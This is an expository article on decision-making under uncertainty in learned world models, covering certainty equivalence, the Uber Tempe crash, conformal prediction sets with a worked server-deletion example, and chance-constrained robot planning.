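# How uncertainty in a learned world model should shape an agent's actions

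## From an uncertain estimate to an action

A robot, a driverless car and a language model that runs commands on a computer all have to act on facts they cannot observe directly, so each works from an estimate. A world model is what an agent uses to estimate the current state of its environment and predict what its actions will do. Engineers can write such a model by hand, from physics and measurement, but they increasingly train it on data. Trained models make errors that nobody can list in advance, and those errors affect the agent's actions. Control theorists have asked since about 1960 how a decision-maker should allow for error in its estimates. The question has come up again with cars that use neural networks to detect their surroundings and software agents that read the output of other programs.

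Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds that researchers apply the term "world model" to learned simulators, video generators and models that predict observations and actions together. The broad definition above covers all three.

### The loop and its formal model

The agent repeatedly receives an observation, revises its belief, predicts where each available action would lead, and acts. Its action changes the environment, which produces the next observation. The state is the set of facts about the environment that matter for the decision, whether or not the agent can observe them. The belief is the probability the agent assigns to each possible state, given what it has observed. A policy is the rule that turns what the agent knows into an action.

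The standard mathematical model of this cycle is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of sets of states, actions and observations, two probability distributions, and a reward or cost for each combination of state and action. The distribution p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that state s changes to s′ after action a, and p(o | s) gives the probability of observing o in state s. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and "partially observable" means that the agent receives o but not s.

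The agent updates its belief in two steps. It first uses p(s′ | s, a) to update its old belief for what its last action may have done. Then it multiplies the probability of each state by p(o | s) for the observation it received, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a robot gives a doorway a 0.70 chance of being clear, and its detector reports "clear" 90% of the time when the doorway is clear and 20% of the time when something blocks it. One report of "clear" raises the belief to 0.91. If the next report is "blocked", and the errors in the two reports are independent, the belief falls only to 0.57 because the earlier report still counts.

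When the dynamics are linear and the noise is Gaussian, the belief is a bell curve, and the two steps reduce to short formulas for its mean and variance, known as the Kalman filter. In a learned world model, the two distributions are themselves estimates, so the agent's belief can be wrong even if it does the arithmetic correctly.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and calibration

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or a further check can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the situation itself, and more training data does not remove it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each for a software agent. A model with outdated knowledge of a fact is epistemically uncertain and should look the fact up. An instruction with several valid readings creates aleatoric uncertainty, and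 the agent should ask the user which one they meant.

The same predicted probability can come from different mixes of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two equally plausible models predict whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step out. If both give a 50% chance, the average is 50% and, according to these models, the uncertainty is all aleatoric. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but the models disagree, and evidence could show which is right. In information theory, the total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Its aleatoric part is the average entropy of the separate predictions, and the remainder, which measures their disagreement, is epistemic. The total is 1 bit in both cases, but in the second about 0.47 bits are aleatoric and 0.53 epistemic.

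Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. If a detector reports a confidence of 0.9 for a hundred detections, about ninety should be correct. If a distance sensor has normally distributed errors and a stated standard deviation of 0.4 m, the true distance should be within 0.8 m of the reading about 95% of the time.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. As Lin and colleagues point out, a forecaster who always gives the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell good cases from bad. Calibration on average can also hide errors under particular conditions. Suppose a detector always reports 0.9 confidence, is right 95% of the time by day and 70% at night, and is used four times by day for every time at night. It is calibrated overall because it is right 90% of the time, but its confidence is 20 percentage points too high at night.

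### Acting as if the estimate were true

Using the whole distribution in every decision takes work. A simpler approach is certainty equivalence, in which the agent takes its best estimate, usually the mean of the belief, and acts as if it were the truth. A common design for autonomous vehicles does this, with a learned perception module that estimates the state and a separate controller that takes the estimate as given. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) cites certainty equivalence, "under appropriate assumptions", as one reason for the design. It also shows that outside those assumptions, in simulated rain and fog, the perception error grows, and in one scene the software fails to detect the car ahead.

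In one well-known case, treating the estimated state as the true state is optimal. The next state must be a linear function of the present state and the action, the observation a linear function of the state, the noise in both Gaussian, and the cost quadratic, so that doubling an error quadruples its cost. The best action is then −Kŝ, where ŝ is the Kalman filter's mean and K is the gain that the designer would choose if the state were visible. Designers can therefore build the estimator and the controller separately and the combination will still be optimal, a result that control theorists call the separation principle.

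A one-step version shows why uncertainty does not affect the choice of action. Let θ be the ideal action, unknown to the agent, with mean m and variance P under its belief, and let action u have cost (u − θ)². The expected cost is (u − m)² + P. The agent's action does not change P, so the best choice is m however large P is. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) compares this with a fourth-power cost, for which the expected cost is (u − m)⁴ + 6P(u − m)² + 3P². Here uncertainty does increase the cost of deviating from m, but m is still the best choice because equal errors on either side have the same cost.

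Over many steps, the argument also requires that the agent's current action not affect the accuracy of later estimates. The Kalman filter meets this condition because the model determines the filter's variance in advance. The proof is still harder than it looks. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (Georgiou and Lindquist, 2011) attributes the difficulty to the circular dependence between control and observation, and reports that some early treatments took inadmissible shortcuts.

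Hard safety limits break certainty equivalence. If a planner steers its estimate right up to a limit, and errors are symmetric, the true position is over the limit half the time. A quadratic cost has no such threshold. Constraints also affect later steps of a plan. For linear systems with constraints, *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) proves that certainty equivalence remains optimal when the agent plans a single step, but extends the result to longer plans only for a subset of states.

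Lopsided costs have a similar effect even when there is no limit to stay within. Suppose a truck is backing up to a loading dock. Its stopping error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and each centimetre of overshoot costs nine times as much as a centimetre of shortfall. Expected cost is lowest when the chance of overshooting is one in ten, so the driver should aim about 13 cm short of the dock, whereas a certainty-equivalent driver would aim at the dock itself.

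The subtlest failure is to ignore the information that an action would provide. The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum observed in 1960 that a controller has to both steer a system and probe it, and he named the overlap the dual effect. *Optimal adaptive control with separable drift uncertainty* (2023) equates it with the trade-off between exploration and exploitation in modern machine learning. The model that Wang and colleagues study is simple enough to show the effect by hand. The agent sees y = θu + e, where e is noise of variance 1, so it learns nothing about θ from an action of zero. An action u reduces the variance of its estimate of θ from P to P / (1 + Pu²). Suppose the cost is quadratic, as before, and the agent starts with m = 0 and P = 1. The certainty-equivalent action is 0, and because the agent never learns, its expected cost stays at 1 per step, or 10 over ten steps.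 If it instead tries u = 1 once, the expected cost of that step is 2, but the variance halves. Acting on its new best estimate then has an expected cost of at most 0.5 per step, which brings the ten-step total to at most 6.5. The saving reflects the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before acting.

Physical sensors also produce a dual effect whenever their accuracy depends on where the agent stands. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, gives the examples of walking closer to read a sign and switching on a light before searching a room. In his numerical example, staying near the region where the sensor is accurate yields about three times as much information as moving two units away. Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse argued in the 1970s that, for linear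 systems with quadratic costs, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if there is no dual effect. Corva recounts that Milan Derpich and Serdar Yüksel later found a flaw in one direction of the proof, and a counterexample. A dual effect therefore suggests that acting on the best estimate may be a mistake, but does not prove that it is.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (Fortune, 2019), in Tempe, Arizona. She was walking a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and that the software tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian.

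| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between that lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
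| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal based on its label. It gave a vehicle or a bicycle in a travel lane the goal of following that lane, treated an unknown object as stationary, and gave a pedestrian away from a crosswalk no goal. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the woman as a new object. So although several seconds of readings showed something moving steadily across the road, the software could not use those from before the latest label change to predict her path.

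The labels were bound to be unreliable in a system under development, but the damage came from how the software used them. It generated several possible paths for each object but treated the current label as true in all of them. If it had assigned probabilities to pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle and unknown object, those probabilities would have shifted with each new reading, as the robot's belief about the doorway did, and the software would have taken her sideways motion into account under every label.

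The software's braking rules made matters worse. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that, it would brake as hard as it was permitted to only if doing so would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even if harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Missing a pedestrian does far more harm than a false alarm, and the fixed delay and all-or-nothing rule barely reflected that difference.

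Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, removed the delay and allowed braking to reduce the severity of a crash. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data through the new version, which classified the pedestrian correctly and started to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber ran this simulation itself, and the new version included other changes, so the replay does not isolate the effect of keeping the tracking history. The crash also had causes outside the software. The human operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. The NTSB listed Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight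 of testing among the contributing factors.

### A robot and a software agent

We can compare methods using a much simpler robot, which passes an obstacle in ten steps. The true gap between them must be at least 1.0 m at every step. The robot knows only an estimated gap, which is 2.0 m at one tight step and 4.0 m at the other nine. The error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.4 m. A certainty-equivalent planner ignores this error and drives on because 2.0 m exceeds the required 1.0 m.

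A more careful planner would keep a margin, extra distance that allows for error, but the standard deviation of 0.4 m is not enough to determine how large it should be. The designer also needs to know how often very large errors occur and whether an error at one step tends to persist into the next, and must decide whether to limit the risk at each step or over the whole passage. If the sensor instead supplied a prediction set, a range of distances built to contain the true one with a stated probability, the margin would have to be calculated differently.

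A language-model agent runs the same loop. Its actions include calls to a search engine, a database or another program, and its observations are the results they return. Zhu explains how one network can serve as both policy and world model. If engineers write out an agent's task, observations and actions in order as a single text, training the model to predict each next piece teaches it both to choose actions and to predict their results. He cautions that a model can predict plausible sequences without accurately predicting what an unfamiliar action will do.

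Tool results also make the two kinds of uncertainty harder to tell apart. An unreliable search engine looks purely random at the moment it answers, but Lin and colleagues note that the agent can often reduce its uncertainty by repeating the query or consulting another source.

Suppose a user asks such an agent to free space on a server. It finds a folder of old project files, and a tool returns a log entry that records a completed backup. Whether the agent should delete the folder depends on whether a complete, readable copy exists elsewhere. The log entry is evidence of a copy, but it may be out of date or refer to another folder, and agents do not always doubt faulty tool results as much as they should. Under certainty equivalence, the agent treats the backup as certain and deletes the folder. Yet a wrong deletion may be impossible to undo, a short delay does little harm, and the agent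 could open the backup to check.

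## Which decision rule fits which statement of uncertainty

The decision rules available to the software agent depend on how it states its uncertainty about the backup. If it has only a point estimate, a single answer such as "the backup exists", it is left with certainty equivalence, which means acting as if the estimate were true. If it has a probability, such as 0.97 that the backup exists, it can weigh gains against losses. A prediction set might contain only "the backup exists" or both possible answers, and its coverage is the probability that it contains the truth. With a set, the agent can guard against the worst outcome in the set, but it does not know how likely each outcome is.

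### What a wrong deletion costs

Suppose deleting the folder has a utility of 10 if a good backup exists and −1,000 if none does, and keeping the folder has a utility of 0. The agent can also open the backup first, which lowers utility by 1, and delete the folder only if the backup is good. Assume that this check never errs, and let p be the probability that a good backup exists.

| Action | Backup exists | No backup | Expected utility | At p = 0.97 |
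| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete now | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010p − 1,000 | −20.3 |
| Check first | 9 | −1 | 10p − 1 | 8.7 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises expected utility checks first, even though it is 97% sure that the folder is safe to delete. If p is the probability that it is safe, deleting without checking has an expected utility of 1,010p − 1,000, and checking first has an expected utility of 10p − 1. Skipping the check is better only if p is above 0.999. If p is below 0.1, the agent should leave the folder alone, because a useful deletion is too unlikely to justify checking.

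The value of information follows from the same numbers. At p = 0.97, an agent that cannot check does best to leave the folder alone, for a utility of 0. If it could learn the answer for free, its expected utility would be 9.7, so the answer is worth 9.7, and checking reduces utility by only 1. The value peaks at about 9.9 when p is 0.990, where an agent that could not check would be indifferent between deleting the folder and leaving it. Above that point the value equals 1,000(1 − p), the expected loss that the check averts, and it falls to 1 at p = 0.999. At p = 0.5, where the agent is most uncertain about the backup, the answer is worth only 5.

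### Acting on a calibrated forecast

This arithmetic is only as reliable as the figure of 0.97. If the agent's forecasts are calibrated, it can use them as they stand. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* gives a short proof. Of 1,000 folders for which the agent states 0.97, about 970 will have a backup. Deleting all 1,000 unchecked would therefore lose about 20,300 in total, and checking them all would gain about 8,700, just as the agent calculated. The same argument works for every forecast value, so no policy that uses only the forecast does better on average than choosing the action with the highest expected utility under it. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) calls the two halves of this result "no surprises" (the agent's average loss is what it expected) and "no regrets" (no other way of turning forecasts into actions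 would have reduced that loss).

The condition that the policy has access only to the forecast matters because a forecast that is calibrated overall can still be too high for logs older than the newest files in the folder. The detector that was overconfident at night had the same problem. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about doctors in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. Doctors often have information about a patient that the model lacks, so a doctor who defers to the model's calibrated probability can make worse decisions than one who uses that information.

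Full calibration is also hard when there are many possible outcomes, because the data it requires can grow exponentially with their number. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines how a cautious agent should use a forecaster with a weaker guarantee. The agent considers every relation between forecasts and outcomes that the guarantee allows, and picks the policy with the best worst case. With no guarantee, it ignores the forecast. The paper proves that under decision calibration, the best such policy is to act on the forecast. Decision calibration requires, roughly, that forecasts be right on average within each group of cases that leads to the same action. For the software agent, this means that among the folders it deletes unchecked, the average stated probability of a backup must match the share that have one.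 The same must hold for the folders it checks and for those it leaves alone.

A probability estimated from past cases has its own error. If 970 of 1,000 similar folders had backups, a standard bound that Simeone uses puts the true probability above about 0.923 with 95% confidence. He recommends choosing the action with the best expected utility under the least favourable probability in the plausible range. Here that action is still the check, with a worst-case expected utility of about 8.2. The agent would need far more data to justify skipping the check. To be 95% confident from past cases alone that p exceeds 0.999, it would need about 3,000 similar folders, all with sound backups.

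### Guarantees, prediction sets and the max-min rule

Some decision-makers would give up some average utility to avoid a bad result in nearly every case. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, work out what such an agent needs to know. Let α be the failure rate it will tolerate, X what it observes, Y the unknown outcome and a(X) its action. A utility certificate is a number ν(X), set for each case, that satisfies

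P[u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)] ≥ 1 − α.

The agent's utility reaches the certificate in at least a fraction 1 − α of cases. For a single case with known probabilities, the highest certificate that meets this guarantee for an action is the action's value at risk. Value at risk is a level of utility here, so higher is better despite the name. The agent tries to maximize its average certificate while keeping the guarantee.

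Kiyani and colleagues prove that a well-chosen prediction set is all the information this agent needs, provided it follows the max-min rule. For each action, it finds the lowest utility that any outcome in the set would give, and then it takes the action whose lowest utility is highest:

a(C) = arg max over actions a of the minimum of u(a, y) over outcomes y in C.

The first part of the proof assumes that the agent knows only the set and its coverage. The stated coverage allows the true outcome to always be the member of the set that is worst for the chosen action, so no policy can guarantee more than its worst case within the set. The max-min action has the highest worst-case utility, and it achieves at least that utility whenever the set contains the true outcome, which happens with probability at least 1 − α.

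The second part of the proof shows that an agent can discard the probabilities and keep only a set without losing anything, provided it is the right set. Given any policy and certificate that meet the guarantee, even ones designed with full knowledge of the probabilities, we can collect for each case the outcomes under which the policy's action would reach the certificate. The guarantee ensures that this collection contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α, so it is a valid prediction set, and the max-min action on it does at least as well as the certificate. The best policy can therefore always be written as max-min over some prediction set. But that set depends on the agent's utilities, and an arbitrary set with the same coverage may serve the agent much worse.

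In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so the team's algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, starts from a classifier's estimates and tunes a single parameter on held-out cases until the sets reach the required coverage. It is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that size prediction sets from a model's past errors. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, as long as old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. But a poor classifier lowers the certificates.

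### X-rays and film recommendations

Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses. They drew up the utilities with AI assistance.

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

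Suppose the set of diagnoses is "normal or COVID-19". The worst-case utility is 0 for no action, 2 for either antibiotics or quarantine, and 4 for more tests, so an agent using the max-min rule orders more tests. With these utilities, it orders more tests for every set of two or more diagnoses. An agent that maximises expected utility and assigns probabilities of 70% to "normal" and 30% to COVID-19 would take no action, because the expected utility is 7.0, compared with 5.2 for more tests.

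Acting on the calibrated forecast gave the highest average utility, but it meant taking no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. Risk-Averse Calibration with α = 0.02 cut that share to below 10%, and average utility fell by less than 5%. At every α tested, it also gave higher guaranteed utility than max-min applied to three other kinds of conformal set. In a second experiment, on the MovieLens film ratings, recommending a film had a utility of its rating minus 3, and not recommending it had a utility of 0. With α = 0.05, Risk-Averse Calibration recommended 75% fewer films that the user had rated 1 or 2, and average utility fell by 15%.

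The COVID-19 figure is weaker evidence against expected utility than it looks. If the only candidates are "normal" and COVID-19, taking no action is optimal under the table until the probability of COVID-19 reaches 43%. If leaving 60% of cases untreated is unacceptable, then the table understates the harm of missing the disease. Correcting the table would make the expected-utility agent more cautious as well.

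### What a set leaves out

Hullman and colleagues object that a set does not rank its members. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore has no single best way to use one. Suppose three diagnoses, A, B and C, have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a 95% set contains B and C. One reader might keep the prior ratio of B to C and assign them 63% and 32%, leaving 5% for A. Another might split the probability evenly between B and C and ignore A. The two readers could reasonably choose different treatments. The max-min rule resolves the choice only for someone who wants to protect against the worst case, and Hullman and colleagues accept that people may want this in some medical decisions.

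They also warn that people misread coverage. A standard 95% guarantee is an average over cases, and coverage for a particular kind of case can be much lower. An agent that deletes without checking in 4 cases out of 100 can therefore still meet the guarantee, even if every one of those deletions is a mistake.

*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) requires the guarantee to hold separately for each action. This is harder because the sets determine which action the agent takes, so changing a set can move a case from one action's group to another's. The paper's method calibrates a separate threshold for each action. On the chest X-rays with α = 0.05, it was the only method tested that met the target for every action, and the average set grew only from 3.25 to 3.37 diagnoses out of four. Sets that large rarely identify the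 disease, but under the table above they are enough to justify ordering tests.

### Coverage has to match the stakes

If the software agent uses a 95% prediction set, the set can contain only "backup exists", because the agent gives that outcome a probability of 0.97. Within that set, deleting is worth 10, checking 9 and leaving the folder alone 0, so the max-min rule makes the agent delete, at an expected utility of −20.3. The calculation is correct, since the agent gets 10 from deleting with a probability of 0.97, which makes the value at risk 10 at α = 0.05. The mistake was to tolerate a 5% failure rate when one failure has a utility of −1,000.

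Since skipping the check pays only when p is above 0.999, a set that licenses unchecked deletion needs coverage of at least 99.9%.

Raising the coverage prevents the reckless deletion but does not lead the agent to check. At 99% coverage the set must contain both outcomes, so the worst cases are −1,000 for deleting, −1 for checking and 0 for leaving the folder alone, and the agent leaves it alone. An agent using max-min will not check at any level of coverage, although checking has the highest expected utility for every p between 0.1 and 0.999. The X-ray table avoids this problem because ordering tests has a better worst case than the alternatives whenever the diagnosis is in doubt.

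Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, repair the rule by counting what might happen outside the set. They minimise the highest expected loss that is consistent with the coverage. For each action this is

worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term applies only if the loss outside is greater. Measure the software agent's losses as shortfalls from the best possible utility of 10, and keep the 95% set that contains only "backup exists". Deleting then has a loss of 0 inside the set and 1,010 outside, for a total of 50.5. Checking comes to 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, and leaving the folder alone to 10. The agent checks, and it would go on checking until α fell below 0.001, the same threshold as before.

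The derivation assumes that coverage holds separately for each kind of case. Data alone cannot generally ensure this, so Wang and Dobriban tested the rule with ordinary average coverage. With the original X-ray utilities, it performed much like Risk-Averse Calibration, with slightly higher average losses and fewer critical mistakes. When they made the penalty for severe mistakes ten times as large, the losses of Risk-Averse Calibration rose sharply as α grew, while their rule stayed stable and almost eliminated critical mistakes. Its average loss was close to that of acting on the calibrated forecast, which fits the suspicion that the original utility table penalized severe mistakes too lightly.

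Another remedy is to change the measure of risk. As Simeone explains, value at risk limits how often an agent falls short of its certificate, but not how far short it falls. The value at risk of deleting would still be 10 if losing the folder had a utility of −1,000,000. Conditional value at risk is the average utility over the worst fraction α of outcomes, so it reflects the size of rare losses. For deletion at α = 0.05, the worst 5% consists of the 3% of cases with no backup and another 2% in which deletion succeeds. The average is (0.03 × −1,000 + 0.02 × 10) / 0.05 = −596. The same calculation gives 3 for checking and 0 for leaving the folder alone, so the agent checks.

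*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) relates conditional value at risk to prediction sets. Max-min minimises the greatest loss inside the set, while the best action under conditional value at risk minimises the average excess loss outside it. The agent's choice still depends on α. At α = 0.01, the worst 1% of outcomes contains only cases with no backup, so checking scores −1 and the agent again leaves the folder alone.

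## Chance constraints, which cap the probability of failure

The robot makes ten linked decisions as it passes an obstacle, and the whole manoeuvre fails if it comes too close at any one of them. Engineers responsible for a vehicle's safety often prefer to limit this risk directly, rather than assign a penalty to collisions and maximise expected utility. They look for the best plan that satisfies a chance constraint, which requires the probability of breaking a rule to stay below a stated limit.

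An individual chance constraint limits the probability of breaking one rule at one step. A joint chance constraint limits the probability of breaking any rule at any step, which is usually the probability people care about. If the robot has a 1% chance of coming too close at each of ten steps, and the errors are independent, its chance of doing so at least once is 9.6%.

### From a plan to a set of margins

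Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, set out the whole method for vehicles with linear dynamics and Gaussian disturbances. The planner starts from a belief about the present state and works out how the mean and the spread will change along a candidate plan. Suppose a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 10 cm pushes a robot sideways at every step. If the robot never corrects its course, the variances add up, and after ten steps the standard deviation is 32 cm. If it measures its deviation and removes half of it at each step, the standard deviation levels off at about 12 cm. In several dimensions, the covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variances and the relations between them, follows

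Σ(t+1) = (A + BK) Σ(t) (A + BK)ᵀ + W.

Here A describes how the state evolves on its own, B the effect of an action, K the strength of the correction and W the covariance of the new disturbance.

The planner then needs the joint constraint. For the robot, with a limit Δ of 1% for the whole passage, it is

P(gap ≥ 1.0 m at every step) ≥ 1 − Δ.

Computing this probability requires integrating over all ten gaps at once, and the integral has no closed formula. Planners avoid it by using Boole's inequality, which bounds the probability that at least one of several events happens by the sum of their separate probabilities. So if the probability of failure at each step t is at most δₜ, and the ten limits add up to no more than 1%, the joint constraint holds. The inequality is true however the errors are related, so the designer does not need to know whether an error at one step persists into the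 next.

Each individual constraint now concerns a single number, and for a Gaussian error it converts exactly into a margin:

estimated gap ≥ 1.0 m + Φ⁻¹(1 − δₜ) × σ.

The factor Φ⁻¹(1 − δₜ) is a normal quantile, the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian error exceeds with probability δₜ. It is 2.33 for δₜ = 1% and 3.09 for δₜ = 0.1%. The standard deviation σ is measured perpendicular to the boundary that the robot must not cross. After this conversion, the problem contains no probabilities, and an ordinary optimiser can search for the plan that minimises the objective while keeping the margins.

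### Dividing the risk among the steps

The designer still has to choose the ten limits, and the simplest choice is to give every step the same limit, 0.1%. With the robot's standard deviation of 0.4 m, each step then needs a margin of 1.24 m. The tight step has room for only 1.0 m, so the planner rejects the passage. But the other nine steps have far more room than they need, so the designer can shift most of their allowed risk to the tight step.

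| | Tight step | Each of the other nine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated gap | 2.0 m | 4.0 m |
| Room for a margin | 1.0 m | 3.0 m |
| Margin with equal shares | 1.24 m (0.1%) | 1.24 m (0.1%) |
| Margin with unequal shares | 0.95 m (0.9%) | 1.48 m (0.011%) |

If the tight step is allowed a 0.9% chance of failure, the same path meets the same 1% limit. The true probability of coming too close is 0.62%, nearly all of it at the tight step, so splitting the limit equally among the steps ruled out an acceptable plan.

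Choosing the shares is called risk allocation. Ono and colleagues compare it to how a racing driver goes close to the wall at corners, where this saves time, but stays well clear of it on the straight. Their planner optimises the shares together with the path. When the permitted region is convex (roughly, it has no dents or holes) and the cost function is also convex, the whole problem is convex, and standard software solves it reliably. Obstacles make the problem harder because a vehicle avoiding a box must be beyond at least one of its sides, and the planner has to choose which side at each step. In Ono and colleagues' tests, computing time grew exponentially with the number of obstacles.

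The team tested the method on 100 simulated problems in which a vehicle had ten steps to get around a randomly placed obstacle. The limit on the probability of failure was 1%.

| Method | Average probability of failure | Average cost | Average computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimised shares, with course corrections | 0.96% | 0.666 | 55 s |
| Optimised shares, no corrections | 0.95% | 0.672 | 25 s |
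| Equal shares | 0.022% | 0.726 | 0.4 s |
| Planning against 100 random samples | 12.4% | 0.635 | 42 s |

Plans made with equal shares used about a fiftieth of the permitted risk, and their objective value, which the planner minimises, was 9% higher than with optimised shares and corrections. The last method replaces the probability with a count of sampled disturbances that would cause a failure. It reached lower objective values only by exceeding the risk limit, because an optimiser can fit its path to 100 particular disturbances, and the path can then fail on new ones. More samples would help, but with 300 a single problem took over an hour.

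In another test, on a course with several obstacles, a planner that ignored uncertainty had a 94% chance of hitting one. With failure limits of 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%, the chance-constrained planner's failure rates were 9.5%, 0.096% and 0.00095%. The close match confirms the mathematics, but the simulations drew their disturbances from the same Gaussian distribution that the planner assumed, so the test doesn't show how well a Gaussian describes real wind. The limit also applies only at the listed time steps, and one of the planned paths appears to cut across an obstacle between two of them.

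For a robot arm, the boundary between safe and unsafe joint angles is too complicated for a simple margin formula. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (Dai, Schaffert and colleagues, 2018) instead estimates the collision risk at each point of a proposed path by checking a small, weighted set of nearby arm positions. Where the risk exceeds that point's share of the allowed risk, the planner moves the path away from the obstacle and transfers unused risk from other points.

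### When the distribution is itself an estimate

All the margins so far assume that the planner knows the mean and standard deviation of the error, but in practice they are estimates from data. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour (2021), in *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees*, show that a planner that treats these estimates as exact can break the chance constraint. An optimiser pushes the plan right up to the margin, so any optimistic error in the estimated mean takes the risk over the limit. This happens half the time however much data there is, though more data makes the excess risk smaller. With 25 readings, a mean that is one standard error too optimistic turns a 1% risk into 1.7%.

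Their remedy is to enlarge the margin by multiplying the estimated standard deviation by a factor that allows for error in that estimate, and adding a distance that allows for error in the estimated mean. Both corrections shrink to nothing as data accumulates. This guarantees, with high confidence over the data the designer collected, that the plan's probability of failure is below the limit.

Suppose the robot's designer estimated the 0.4 m from test readings and wants 99% confidence in each of the two corrections. At the tight step, which has a 0.9% share, the margin is 1.26 m after 100 readings, 1.04 m after 1,000 and 0.97 m after 10,000. The robot is allowed to pass only after about 3,000 readings, although the path was safe enough from the start.

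Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour found a similar drawback in a simulation with two walls in uncertain positions, a 5% limit on the probability of failure and 1,259 samples of each wall. Their plans failed 1% to 2% of the time, compared with 4.8% for a planner that knew the true mean and covariance. A third planner made no assumption about the distribution and had to avoid every sampled wall position. It failed at most 1% of the time but took the widest detour, and its optimisation problem had 25,292 constraints, compared with 132 for theirs.

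The corrected margin still relies on a Gaussian. Ekenberg, Renganathan and Olofsson (2022), in *Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation*, drop that assumption because it can badly misstate the risk. Their planner builds paths from randomly sampled motions and protects against every distribution with the given mean and variance. The margin becomes

√((1 − δ)/δ) × σ,

which at 1% is 9.95 standard deviations, or 3.98 m for the robot.

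| Limit for one step | Gaussian margin | Margin from mean and variance alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.51 m | 1.20 m |
| 1% | 0.93 m | 3.98 m |
| 0.1% | 1.24 m | 12.6 m |

No smaller margin would be safe for every such distribution. At the tight step, for instance, the sensor might overstate the gap by 1.0 m in 13.8% of cases, which puts the robot at the limit, and understate it by 16 cm in the rest. These errors average zero and have a standard deviation of exactly 0.4 m. Ekenberg and colleagues use the same relation in reverse to allocate risk. They work out the smallest risk limit each step of a path could satisfy, then check whether the total is acceptable. For the robot's path the total is 29.5%, compared with 0.62% for Gaussian errors. Even a single step with a 4.0 m gap needs a limit of 1.7%, more than is allowed for the whole passage.

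This much caution makes sense only if the designer knows almost nothing about the shape of the error distribution. Testing would soon reveal a sensor that behaved like the one above. The robust margin also takes the mean and variance as known, so it does not solve the earlier problem. Conformal prediction, which does not assume a distribution, offers a compromise between the two approaches.

### Learned predictors inside the constraint

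A chance constraint can use a neural network's predictions, but the network must also reliably estimate how uncertain they are. The survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) notes that many networks that forecast obstacle movement give no calibrated uncertainty, which can make plans unsafe when the forecasts are wrong.

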